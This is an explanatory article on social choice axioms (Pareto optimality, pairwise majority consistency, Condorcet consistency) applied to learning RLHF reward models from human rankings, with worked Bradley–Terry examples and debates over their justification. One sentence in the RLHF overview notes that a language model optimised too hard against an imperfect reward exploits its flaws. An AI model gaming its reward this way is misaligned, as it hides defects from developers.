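# Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency in learning rewards from rankings

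## Learning a reward from people's rankings

Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency are two standards for judging a method that combines many people's rankings into one. Pareto optimality requires the combined ranking to keep every preference that everyone shares. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to agree with the majority on every pair of options, whenever the majority's preferences form a ranking. Both standards come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and theorists developed them with elections in mind. Since 2020, researchers have also applied them to training AI systems. Developers of language models collect people's rankings of a model's responses and fit one scoring function to all of them. When people disagree, the fitting procedure settles the disagreement, and the two standards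 help developers judge whether it does so reasonably.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a second model, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward, that predicts how much people would like the response. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

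Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the scheme on Atari games and simulated robots. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of these judgments was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a handwritten reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. In the reinforcement learning step, they also subtracted a penalty when the language model drifted from its starting point, because optimising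 too hard against an imperfect reward exploits its flaws.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes its role as matching style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Nobody knows the "correct" reward of a response, so the training data cannot contain it. The data contain only records of someone preferring one response to another. To get from these records to numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the rewards of responses $a$ and $b$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

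$$\Pr(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood: choose the rewards under which the observed comparisons are most probable. In practice developers minimise an equivalent quantity, the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Each comparison adds to the sum

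$$\ln(1 + e^{x}),$$

where $x$ is the reward of the rejected response minus the reward of the preferred one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose an annotator preferred $a$ to $b$. If $r(a) = 3$ and $r(b) = 1$, then $x = -2$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-2})$, about 0.127, and the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 88 percent. If the two rewards are swapped, then $x = 2$, the loss is about 2.127, and the probability is 12 percent. Equal rewards give a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693. Widening the gap beyond 2 in the correct direction can lower the loss by at most the remaining 0.127, while each further unit of gap in the wrong direction raises it by nearly one.

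Suppose many annotators compare the same pair, and a share $p$ of them prefer $a$. Their combined loss on that pair is lowest when the model's probability equals $p$, which happens at a reward gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If three in four prefer $a$, the best gap is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. If everyone does, a larger gap is always slightly better, so no finite gap is best. The more the annotators disagree, the smaller the best gap. But with more than two responses, the rewards usually cannot match the best gap for every pair at once, so the fitted rewards are a compromise among them.

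### Noise or disagreement

The formula gives each choice a probability, and one explanation for the randomness is human error. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) traces this reading to the marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that each vote is a noisy estimate of a true ranking and that a voting rule should look for the ranking most likely to be the true one. Maximum likelihood suits this view well, just as it suits repeated measurements of one length. The model can also include a separate term for error. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, however large the difference between the two clips being compared. Treating disagreement as error seems about right when people are judging which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

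The assumption that annotators' rankings are noisy versions of a single true ranking seems less plausible for many of the things people ask a chatbot. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair. One annotator prefers a response that urges honesty, and another prefers one that urges staying out of it. Both may have read carefully and reported exactly what they think. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that such differences are legitimate and come from different values or priorities. In that case there is no single true ranking, and fitting one reward to the annotators' answers aggregates their preferences, even if nobody intended it to.

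A case that Noothigattu and colleagues discuss shows how easily a model of one decision maker can be applied to many people. Rachel Freedman and colleagues had asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two kidney patients should receive a donated kidney. They pooled everyone's answers, fitted one Bradley–Terry model to them, and used the resulting ranking of patient profiles to help a kidney exchange algorithm set priorities. Pooling is a sensible way to gain statistical accuracy, but the noise model describes one person judging the options imprecisely, and some of the workers presumably disagreed about who deserves a kidney.

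Agreement rates do not show whether labelers disagree because of carelessness or because of different values. The contractors who supplied training data to Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and either cause could produce that figure. In a more informative experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the left-out group with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had trained on, so most of what they had learned was common to the labelers. However, OpenAI had chosen these contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how far the wider public would agree.

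Whether disagreement is treated as noise or as a real difference in what people want, the loss, the data and the fitted rewards are the same, but the method has to pass a different test. If the disagreement is noise, the test is whether the estimate approaches the true reward as data accumulate. If people really do want different things, there is no single true reward to approach, and the test is how the method treats the preferences it receives.

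### Treating the fit as an election

In social choice theory, the items to rank are called *candidates*. Here they are usually responses to a prompt. Each source of rankings is a *voter*, normally a human annotator. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) instead treats written principles as voters, so the voter for helpfulness ranks responses from most to least helpful. The list of all the voters' rankings is the *profile*. For two candidates $a$ and $b$, $w_{a \succ b}$ is the share of voters who rank $a$ above $b$.

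Here is a profile with three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 rank $a$ above $b$, so $w_{a \succ b} = 2/3$. In the same way two voters out of three rank $b$ above $c$, and two out of three rank $c$ above $a$. The *majority graph* records these results: it has a point for each candidate and an arrow from one candidate to another when more than half the voters prefer the first. In this profile the arrows run from $a$ to $b$, from $b$ to $c$, and from $c$ back to $a$. That is a *Condorcet cycle*. Every voter has a perfectly orderly ranking and the majority has none. No reward function can match all three majorities either, since no numbers satisfy $r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a)$. (If each candidate can have any reward at all, the Bradley–Terry fit to this profile is a three-way tie.)

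A reward function assigns a number to each candidate, and Ge and colleagues point out that sorting the candidates from highest reward to lowest gives a ranking. The whole procedure of fitting a reward to people's rankings and then sorting by it therefore takes in a profile and returns a ranking, as a voting rule does. Theorists can ask the same questions about this procedure that they ask about voting rules.

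Sorting responses by reward discards the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which the reinforcement learning step uses along with their order. In the idealised case described by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, up to a common factor, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets how far the language model may move from its starting point. If $\beta = 1$ and two responses were equally likely at the start, a reward gap of 2 makes the better one about 7.4 times as likely as the other, while a gap of 0.1 makes it about 1.1 times as likely, even though the ranking is the same in both cases. A good ranking therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the trained model, and Halpern and colleagues stress that the behaviour is what matters in the end.

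Questions about voting rules usually take the form of *axioms*, which in social choice theory are requirements on a rule rather than self-evident truths. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes an axiom as a constraint on the map from individual rankings to a collective one. The constraint must hold for every profile the rule might receive, so a single counterexample shows that a rule fails.

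In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that reasonable axioms can conflict. He considered rules that accept any profile and always return a complete, cycle-free ranking. He also required that the rule respect unanimous preferences, and that its ordering of $a$ and $b$ depend only on how the voters order $a$ and $b$. With three or more candidates, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one voter's strict preferences always prevail. Most theorists responded by giving up the last condition, which leaves many rules that can give different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) constructs a profile of 23 voters and three candidates on which three well-known voting methods each rank a different candidate first.

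Learning a reward from rankings differs from an election in two ways. First, a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has ranked, because the language model keeps producing new ones, whereas in an election every candidate is on the ballot. Developers therefore compute the reward from features of the response, using a formula whose parameters they fit to the data. Second, this formula limits which rankings are possible, a restriction absent from ordinary voting theory.

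The other difference is that each person supplies very little data. A textbook voter ranks every alternative, while an annotator compares a few responses to a few prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that, because of cost, only one contractor labelled most of their comparisons. With a single label per pair, the observed share $w_{a \succ b}$ is always 0 or 1, and a majority of the annotators could hold the opposite view without the data showing it. Ge and colleagues still assume complete rankings to simplify the theory, but they consider the assumption inessential. Hollender and Kraiczy let each voter contribute just a list of pairwise comparisons.

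### How the question arose

For a long time, the statistical and axiomatic studies of voting developed separately. Noothigattu and colleagues date their combination to 2014, when Azari Soufiani and co-authors checked whether maximum likelihood estimators for two models of noisy rankings satisfy basic axioms. The 2020 paper by Noothigattu and colleagues extended this work to pairwise comparisons and to a family of models, including Bradley–Terry, in which each candidate has its own freely adjustable score. The results were mostly reassuring. Maximum likelihood respects a version of unanimity suited to pooled comparisons. It can overrule a consistent majority, but Noothigattu and colleagues did not think this very damaging.

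The spread of RLHF after ChatGPT gave the subject a much larger application. A workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 led to the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, who argued that developers should draw on social choice theory when deciding whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Over the same months, Ge and colleagues, again including Ariel Procaccia, worked on the technical side. They replaced the free scores with a reward that is a weighted sum of a response's features, which is closer to how reward models operate. With this restriction, the reassuring half of the 2020 result no longer holds, and standard training can rank $b$ above $a$ even though every voter prefers $a$.

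Research in 2026 started from that failure. Hollender and Kraiczy asked whether a more flexible reward model, or a better choice of comparisons, would restore agreement with unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues held the features and comparisons fixed and measured how far the rewards must depart from a weighted sum for both axioms to hold.

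## What Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency require

Suppose each of $n$ voters ranks all the candidates, with no ties. Let $\pi$ be the profile of these rankings, and let $f(\pi)$ be the ranking that a rule $f$ returns after fitting a reward function $r$ and sorting the candidates by it. Suppose for now that no two candidates receive the same reward.

### The definitions

Ge and colleagues define Pareto optimality (PO) as a condition on every profile $\pi$ and every pair of candidates $a$ and $b$:

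$$\text{if } w_{a \succ b}(\pi) = 1, \text{ then } a \succ_{f(\pi)} b.$$

PO requires the output to rank $a$ above $b$ whenever every voter does. If even one voter disagrees, the requirement no longer applies to that pair. PO therefore permits only the voter's own ranking when there is one voter, and any ranking when voters disagree about every pair.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) relies on the idea of a majority ranking. A ranking $\sigma$ is a majority ranking for $\pi$ if, for every pair of candidates,

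$$a \succ_{\sigma} b \quad \text{exactly when} \quad w_{a \succ b}(\pi) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A rule satisfies PMC if $f(\pi) = \sigma$ whenever $\pi$ has a majority ranking $\sigma$. Where the form of the reward function rules out some rankings, Ge and colleagues require this only if the rule can output $\sigma$. A profile has at most one majority ranking, because a majority ranking settles the order of every pair.

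Suppose three voters rank the candidates $abc$, $bac$ and $cab$, from best to worst. Two of the three rank $a$ above $b$, two rank $a$ above $c$, and two rank $b$ above $c$. The majority ranking is therefore $abc$, and PMC requires the rule to return it. No pair is unanimous, so PO alone would allow any output, including $cba$, which reverses all three majorities.

### Arrow's condition and Condorcet's criterion

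Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody. PO applies this idea to every pair in a ranking, not just to the outcome society ends up with. The ranking version is Arrow's requirement that a rule respect unanimous preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls it Weak Pareto and states it for strict preferences. Arrow let individuals be indifferent between options, and the condition doesn't apply to a pair if even one person is indifferent between the two. That can't happen here because all the voters submit strict rankings. Hollender and Kraiczy treat PO and Arrow's condition as the same requirement, which they also call unanimity.

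PMC extends Condorcet's criterion from single winners to rankings. The criterion says that a Condorcet winner, a candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate in head-to-head comparisons, should win. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) introduced the extension in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, while studying how many noisy votes a rule needs to recover a true ranking. They believed that the resulting family of rules was new. Under their definition, if the majority graph has an arrow between every two candidates and contains no cycle, the rule must return the one ranking that agrees with all the arrows.

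In such a graph with $m$ candidates, the top candidate beats $m-1$ others, the next beats $m-2$, and so on down to the last, which beats none. Each candidate in a majority ranking is therefore the Condorcet winner once those above it are removed. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that any method satisfying Condorcet's criterion can be turned into a ranking rule that satisfies PMC by repeatedly placing the winner next in the ranking and deleting it from every ballot.

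When a majority ranking exists, PMC determines the whole output, whereas Condorcet's criterion determines only first place. But the condition for a majority ranking is harder to meet. Among nine responses, a Condorcet winner has to win eight pairwise contests, and the other 28 don't matter. A majority ranking exists only if all 36 contests have a winner and the results contain no cycle.

### How the two axioms are related

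A majority ranking never reverses a unanimous preference. Let $\sigma$ be a majority ranking and suppose every voter ranks $a$ above $b$. Then $w_{a \succ b} = 1 > 1/2$, so $a \succ_\sigma b$ by definition. A rule that satisfies PMC therefore also satisfies PO on any profile that has a majority ranking.

When a profile has no majority ranking, PMC requires nothing and PO is easy to meet, since any voter's ranking contains every unanimous preference. One rule that satisfies both axioms returns the majority ranking if there is one and the third voter's ranking otherwise. This rule is not attractive, but it shows that the two axioms are compatible, at least when a rule can output any ranking.

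Neither axiom implies the other. A dictatorship that always copies voter 1's ranking satisfies PO, because voter 1 shares every unanimous preference. It fails PMC whenever a majority ranking exists and differs from voter 1's. With two candidates and three voters, this happens when voter 1 prefers $a$ and the other two prefer $b$.

The following profile shows PO at work where PMC requires nothing, and it also shows how a rule can satisfy PMC and fail PO:

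| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a | d |
| 3 | c | a | d | b |

Majorities of two to one prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. These preferences form a cycle, so there is no majority ranking and PMC permits all 24 orders of the four candidates. But every voter ranks $a$ above $d$, so PO excludes the 12 orders that place $d$ above $a$.

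Suppose a committee holds a series of majority votes. It compares $a$ with $c$, then the winner with $b$, then that winner with $d$, and ranks the final winner first. In this profile $c$ beats $a$, $b$ beats $c$, and $d$ beats $b$, so $d$ comes first. The committee then deletes $d$ and repeats the process with the remaining candidates, which puts $b$ second, $c$ third and $a$ last. It has ranked $d$ first and $a$ last even though all three voters prefer $a$ to $d$. The procedure still satisfies PMC, because a Condorcet winner wins every vote it takes part in, which makes the procedure an instance of the recipe that Caragiannis and colleagues describe.

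The committee never voted on $a$ against $d$, so none of its votes overruled a unanimous preference. In such a vote, $a$ would have won three to nil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* prove that, in general, pairwise majority voting respects unanimity even when its results form a cycle. A rule that turns a cyclic majority graph into a ranking has to disregard at least one arrow, and it may disregard a unanimous one. This is always avoidable, because the unanimous arrows all agree with voter 1's ranking and so cannot form a cycle by themselves. The method of Nasipuri and colleagues uses this fact by removing only non-unanimous majority constraints until no cycle remains.

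PO does imply PMC for majority-only rules, which social choice theorists call C1 rules. These rules use only the direction of each majority, not its size. Suppose a profile has the majority ranking $\sigma$. Ge and colleagues compare it with a second profile in which every voter submits $\sigma$. The majorities have the same directions in both profiles, so a majority-only rule must give both the same output. Every preference in $\sigma$ is unanimous in the second profile, so PO requires the rule to return $\sigma$ there, and therefore for the first profile too. The converse is false, because with an odd number of voters the committee's procedure uses only the directions of the majorities and satisfies PMC but not PO.

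### Condorcet consistency and majority consistency

Two other axioms about majorities appear alongside PMC. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, state both for rules that output a ranking. Condorcet consistency requires that

$$\text{if } w_{c^* \succ c}(\pi) > \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ for every other candidate } c, \text{ then } f(\pi) \text{ ranks } c^* \text{ first.}$$

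Majority consistency requires that if more than half the voters rank $c^*$ first, then $f(\pi)$ ranks $c^*$ first.

Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency. If more than half the voters rank $c^*$ first, those voters prefer it to every other candidate, so $c^*$ is a Condorcet winner. Shah notes in lecture slides on voting that the converse is false, since electing the candidate with the most first-place votes satisfies majority consistency but not Condorcet consistency.

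Nasipuri and colleagues call Condorcet consistency a weaker version of PMC, but this is true only on profiles that have a majority ranking. The majority ranking begins with the Condorcet winner, and PMC fixes all the other places too. If a profile has a Condorcet winner but no majority ranking, PMC requires nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues themselves give a linear program and prove that its solutions always satisfy PO and PMC but can fail Condorcet consistency. The table below shows what each axiom requires for three profiles, two of them from the examples above.

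| The three voters' rankings | PO | PMC | Condorcet consistency | Majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc, bac, cab | nothing | the ranking abc | a first | nothing |
| abcd, acdb, dbca | nothing | nothing | a first | a first |
| adbc, bcad, cadb | a above d | nothing | nothing | nothing |

For $abc$, $bac$ and $cab$, the output $acb$ satisfies Condorcet consistency but fails PMC. In the profile $abcd$, $acdb$ and $dbca$, two of the three voters rank $a$ first, but majorities prefer $b$ to $c$, $c$ to $d$, and $d$ to $b$. The rule that falls back on the third voter's ballot would return $dbca$, which ranks $a$ last. That rule satisfies both PO and PMC, so the two together don't prevent a candidate that most voters rank first from coming last. Ge and colleagues check majority consistency separately when they propose their own rule.

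### Ties and cycles

A profile lacks a majority ranking if its majorities form a cycle or if some pair is tied. A tie rules out a majority ranking because the definition requires one candidate to be ranked above another exactly when a majority prefers it. If half the voters prefer $b$ to $c$ and half prefer $c$ to $b$, neither has a majority, but any ranking must put one above the other. Ties cannot occur when the voters' rankings are complete and the number of voters is odd.

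PMC constrains either the whole ranking or none of it. It requires nothing if even one pair of candidates is tied, or if the majority preferences contain a cycle, even one among three candidates near the bottom of everyone's ballot. Suppose four voters submit $abc$, $abc$, $acb$ and $cba$. Candidate $a$ beats each of the others by three votes to one, but $b$ and $c$ tie. Under the definition that Ge and colleagues use, PMC would let a rule rank $a$ last.

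Nasipuri and colleagues define PMC slightly differently. They require $r(a) > r(b)$ whenever a strict majority prefers $a$ to $b$, provided the majority graph has no cycle. A tie removes an arrow from the graph without creating a cycle, so their requirement can still apply when some pairs are tied. In the four-voter example, their definition requires $a$ to come first but allows $b$ and $c$ to follow in either order. The two definitions are equivalent for complete rankings from an odd number of voters.

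PMC constrains the result only when a majority ranking exists, and how often one exists depends on how the voters' preferences are structured. Preferences are single-peaked if the responses to a prompt can be placed on a line, such as from bluntest to gentlest, so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters rule out majority cycles, so a majority ranking exists. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies his theorem to AI benchmarks, with performance metrics as the voters and AI models as the candidates. At the other extreme, Xiao and colleagues cite a result that when preferences are randomly generated, even with just three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real annotators' preferences presumably fall somewhere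 between these cases.

### Variants of the definitions

Papers on reward learning differ in how they treat candidates with equal rewards. Suppose every voter prefers $a$ to $b$ and the reward function gives both 1.3. Hollender and Kraiczy, like Nasipuri and colleagues, require a strict inequality, $r(a) > r(b)$, so they would say this violates PO. Noothigattu and colleagues require only $r(a) \geq r(b)$, and conference slides by Ge and colleagues also use the weak inequality. In their paper, Ge and colleagues have the rule output a strict ranking consistent with the rewards, so whether this example violates PO depends on how the rule breaks the tie. They state that their results hold however the rule breaks ties.

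A reward function that gives every candidate the same number satisfies the weak version on every profile. Nasipuri and colleagues rule this out by requiring a gap of at least some fixed $\eta > 0$ between the two rewards. Proving that a method fails the weak version is a stronger negative result than proving that it fails the strict one, because it shows that the method reverses a preference. For positive results, it is stronger to prove that a method satisfies the strict version.

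Other variants deal with incomplete data. For Hollender and Kraiczy, PO applies only to pairs on which all $n$ voters gave the same answer, and a majority means more than $n/2$ voters, where $n$ includes those who never compared the pair. They also extend PO to comparisons that nobody has made. Xiao and colleagues instead use the share of comparisons actually made. Suppose 40 of 100 voters compare $a$ with $b$ and all 40 prefer $a$. Under Hollender and Kraiczy's definitions, the pair has neither unanimity nor a majority, so PMC requires nothing for the entire profile. Under Xiao and colleagues' definitions, the preference is unanimous.

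PO can be impossible to satisfy if it counts only the comparisons that were made. With one label per pair, every pair is trivially unanimous, and if the labels are $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$, no ranking agrees with all three. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which $a$ beats $b$ 100 times, $b$ beats $c$ once, and $c$ beats $a$ once. Even if PO allowed ties and only forbade reversing an uncontradicted preference, the rewards would have to satisfy $r(a) \geq r(b) \geq r(c) \geq r(a)$, so all three would be equal. Two comparisons would then prevent the rewards from reflecting the 100 in which $a$ beat $b$. It seems better to put $a$ above $b$.

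Noothigattu and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for this axiom, which they call Pareto efficiency. If $a$ beats $b$ more often than $b$ beats $a$, and $a$ has more wins and fewer losses than $b$ against every other candidate, the rule must give $a$ at least as high a reward as $b$. If every annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ and compares every pair enough times, the pooled data will very probably meet this condition.

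Some work states the axiom in terms of the trained model's behaviour rather than a ranking. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines Pareto efficiency to mean that if everyone ranks one response above another, the model is at least as likely to produce the preferred response. A model that produces every response equally often would satisfy this definition, just as giving every response the same reward would satisfy weak inequalities between rewards.

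## Reasons for and against the two axioms

### Unanimity as a minimum standard

The basic argument for Pareto optimality is that a unanimous preference is the strongest sign of consensus annotators can give. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unlikely in practice, but they think the axiom is worth studying because a method that overrides unanimous preferences fails a minimum requirement that every standard voting rule meets.

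Another argument for Pareto optimality is based on counting disagreements. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently, and assume that voters prefer outputs closer to their own rankings. Suppose every voter ranks $a$ above $b$, but the output has $b$ above $a$. Swapping $a$ and $b$, with the other candidates left in place, makes the output agree with every voter about that pair. For any candidate $x$ between them, the old output had $b$ above $x$ and $x$ above $a$. No voter can have agreed with both, since that would mean ranking $b$ above $a$. The swap reverses both comparisons, so each voter agrees with at least as many of them as before. The new output is therefore closer to every voter's ranking, and no voter has a reason to prefer the old one.

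### Agreement for conflicting reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that people can prefer the same thing for contradictory reasons. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will vanish, which they would welcome. The rest love the old way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group is wrong about the traffic and will get an outcome it didn't want. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and thinks it gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge.

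His formal version uses expected utility. Let option $a$ lead to outcome $c$ if some event $E$ happens and to outcome $c'$ if it doesn't, and let option $b$ do the reverse. For example, suppose the first person gives $E$ a probability of 0.8 and values $c$ at 1 and $c'$ at 0, while the second gives $E$ a probability of 0.2 and values $c$ at 0 and $c'$ at 1. Each of them expects 0.8 from $a$ and 0.2 from $b$, so both prefer $a$. But whichever option they choose and whether or not $E$ happens, one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0, so an observer who adds up their utilities has no reason to favour $a$.

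Mongin argues that this can happen even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want the first effect and regret the second, while "sentimentalists" feel the opposite. Both groups support the bridge because each cares more about the effect it likes. Mongin thinks that an observer still has to decide which effects are good, and that the shared preference doesn't help with that.

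The argument assumes that a preference alone gives an outsider no reason to act, which defenders of PO can reject. Mongin sets aside the democratic principle that a people's unanimous decision should take effect, because a decision differs from a preference. If annotation is a kind of vote, his objection is much weaker. But contractors who judge responses on behalf of millions of users seem to supply evidence about what is good for others, in which case their reasons matter.

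Agreement can mislead even when nobody's aims conflict. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and the unanimous answer is wrong, even though both people reasoned correctly from what they had seen.

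Annotators who work alone can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose three fact-checkers compare two responses. All three notice the same two errors in response $b$, and each notices a different error in response $a$. Each sees fewer errors in $a$ and so prefers it, although $a$ contains three errors and $b$ contains two. Mongin points out that the two people in his urn example would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. The fact-checkers would have to compare the errors they had found, because hearing that the others also preferred $a$ would only reassure them.

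These cases count against treating PO as a rule without exceptions, but they do little to justify a reward model that violates it. Comparison data don't include annotators' reasons, so the fitting procedure cannot distinguish spurious agreement from genuine agreement. When it reverses a unanimous preference, it does so because of the features of the responses, whether or not the annotators' reasons conflict. A developer worried about spurious unanimity would do better to ask annotators for their reasons or let them confer.

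### Rare agreement, and principles as voters

A more practical objection is that PO hardly ever applies. If each annotator independently has a 95 percent chance of preferring $a$ to $b$, three annotators will all prefer $a$ about 86 percent of the time, 40 annotators about 13 percent of the time, and 100 annotators less than 1 percent of the time. One careless click is enough to stop PO from applying to a pair. Defenders can answer that a failure of PO usually reflects a wider problem, since a method that reverses a preference shared by all 100 annotators would presumably still reverse it if one of them changed sides.

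Hollender and Kraiczy concede that unanimous agreement becomes unlikely with many raters, but they think PO matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If three principles ranked responses independently, they would agree on a quarter of all pairs. Violating PO in this setting means giving a higher reward to a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another. It is hard to see why a developer who chose those principles would want that.

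Spurious unanimity is also less of a worry here, because even if a response is better on helpfulness and harmlessness for different reasons, the developer endorses both reasons. But PO can still favour a bad response if the list of principles is incomplete. For example, if the list omits privacy, a response that reveals someone's home address can beat another on every listed principle, and PO will then require the reward to rank it higher.

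Some principles cannot act as voters. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who judge a decision rule by several priorities at once, some of which, such as equal treatment, concern how the rule behaves across many cases. For example, the principle that a chatbot should be equally willing to joke about either political party doesn't rank two responses to a single prompt, because which response is better depends on how the chatbot handles other prompts. Flanigan and Si also argue that a person's priorities can conflict so sharply that the person has no settled answer, as when someone must choose between saving a parent and saving a thousand strangers. People who are forced to compare the options give an answer anyway, and with human voters, such arbitrary answers can break a genuine consensus or tip a narrow majority.

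When the rankings come from principles rather than people, PMC is much harder to defend than PO. Accurate, detailed instructions for making a poison might beat a refusal on helpfulness and honesty and lose only on harmlessness, so a two-to-one majority of principles would favour the instructions. The main arguments for majority rule are about people, who have a claim to equal treatment or may each know something about the right answer.

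### Equal treatment of voters

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only method that meets a few simple conditions. The method must produce a winner or a tie for every set of votes. It must treat all voters alike and both options alike. If an option is winning or tied and a voter switches to it, that option must win.

The proof is short. Because the method treats voters alike, only the number of votes for each option matters. Because it treats the options alike, equal numbers must produce a tie. Starting from a tie, one extra vote for $a$ makes $a$ win, and further votes for $a$ cannot undo that. The proof needs small changes if the number of voters is odd or some voters abstain. Any method for two options other than majority rule gives some voters extra weight, favours one of the options, or fails to respond when a voter changes their mind.

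PMC applies majority rule to every pair in a longer ranking, but May's theorem covers only two candidates and doesn't justify that step on its own. With three or more candidates, many methods treat all voters equally, treat all candidates equally, and respond to changes in voters' preferences, yet they can produce different rankings. To extend the argument, a defender of PMC has to add that the order of $a$ and $b$ should depend only on how voters order those two. Most theorists gave up this condition after Arrow, because it cannot hold for every profile. PMC imposes no requirement when the majorities form a cycle, in which case no ranking can follow all of them.

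The added condition has some appeal in reward learning, because the set of candidates is somewhat arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues observe that language models tend to generate many near-copies of the same answer, which can change the rewards that Bradley–Terry training gives to other responses. Adding five paraphrases of another response $c$, however, does not change whether a majority prefers $a$ to $b$.

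### Majorities as evidence of the truth

Condorcet defended majority rule by arguing that majorities tend to be right. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each annotator independently picks it with probability 0.6. The majority is then right about 65 percent of the time with three annotators and about 98 percent of the time with 101.

For several candidates, assume that there is a true ranking and that each voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability $p > 1/2$, with independent errors. If a possible true ranking $\sigma$ agrees with $A$ of the pairwise votes and disagrees with $D$ of them, the probability of those votes is proportional to

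$$p^{A}(1-p)^{D}.$$

Since $p$ is greater than $1 - p$, the most likely true ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes. A majority ranking agrees with the larger side on every pair, so no other ranking can agree with more votes. Under these assumptions, PMC requires a rule to return the most likely true ranking.

Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with a correct method for finding the most likely ranking, but corrects another of his claims. A candidate that beats every other is not always the one most likely to be best. In some situations a better estimate comes from the Borda rule, which adds up all the pairwise votes that each candidate receives. The following profile is an example:

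| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | a | b | c |
| 49 | b | c | a |

The majority ranking is $abc$, which agrees with 202 of the 300 pairwise votes. The two rankings that begin with $b$ are $bac$, which agrees with 200 votes, and $bca$, which agrees with 198. The other ranking that begins with $a$ agrees with only 102. If all six rankings were equally plausible beforehand, then for any $p$ below about 0.56 the two rankings that begin with $b$ are together more probable than the two that begin with $a$, so $b$ is more likely than $a$ to be the best response even though the single most likely ranking puts $a$ first.

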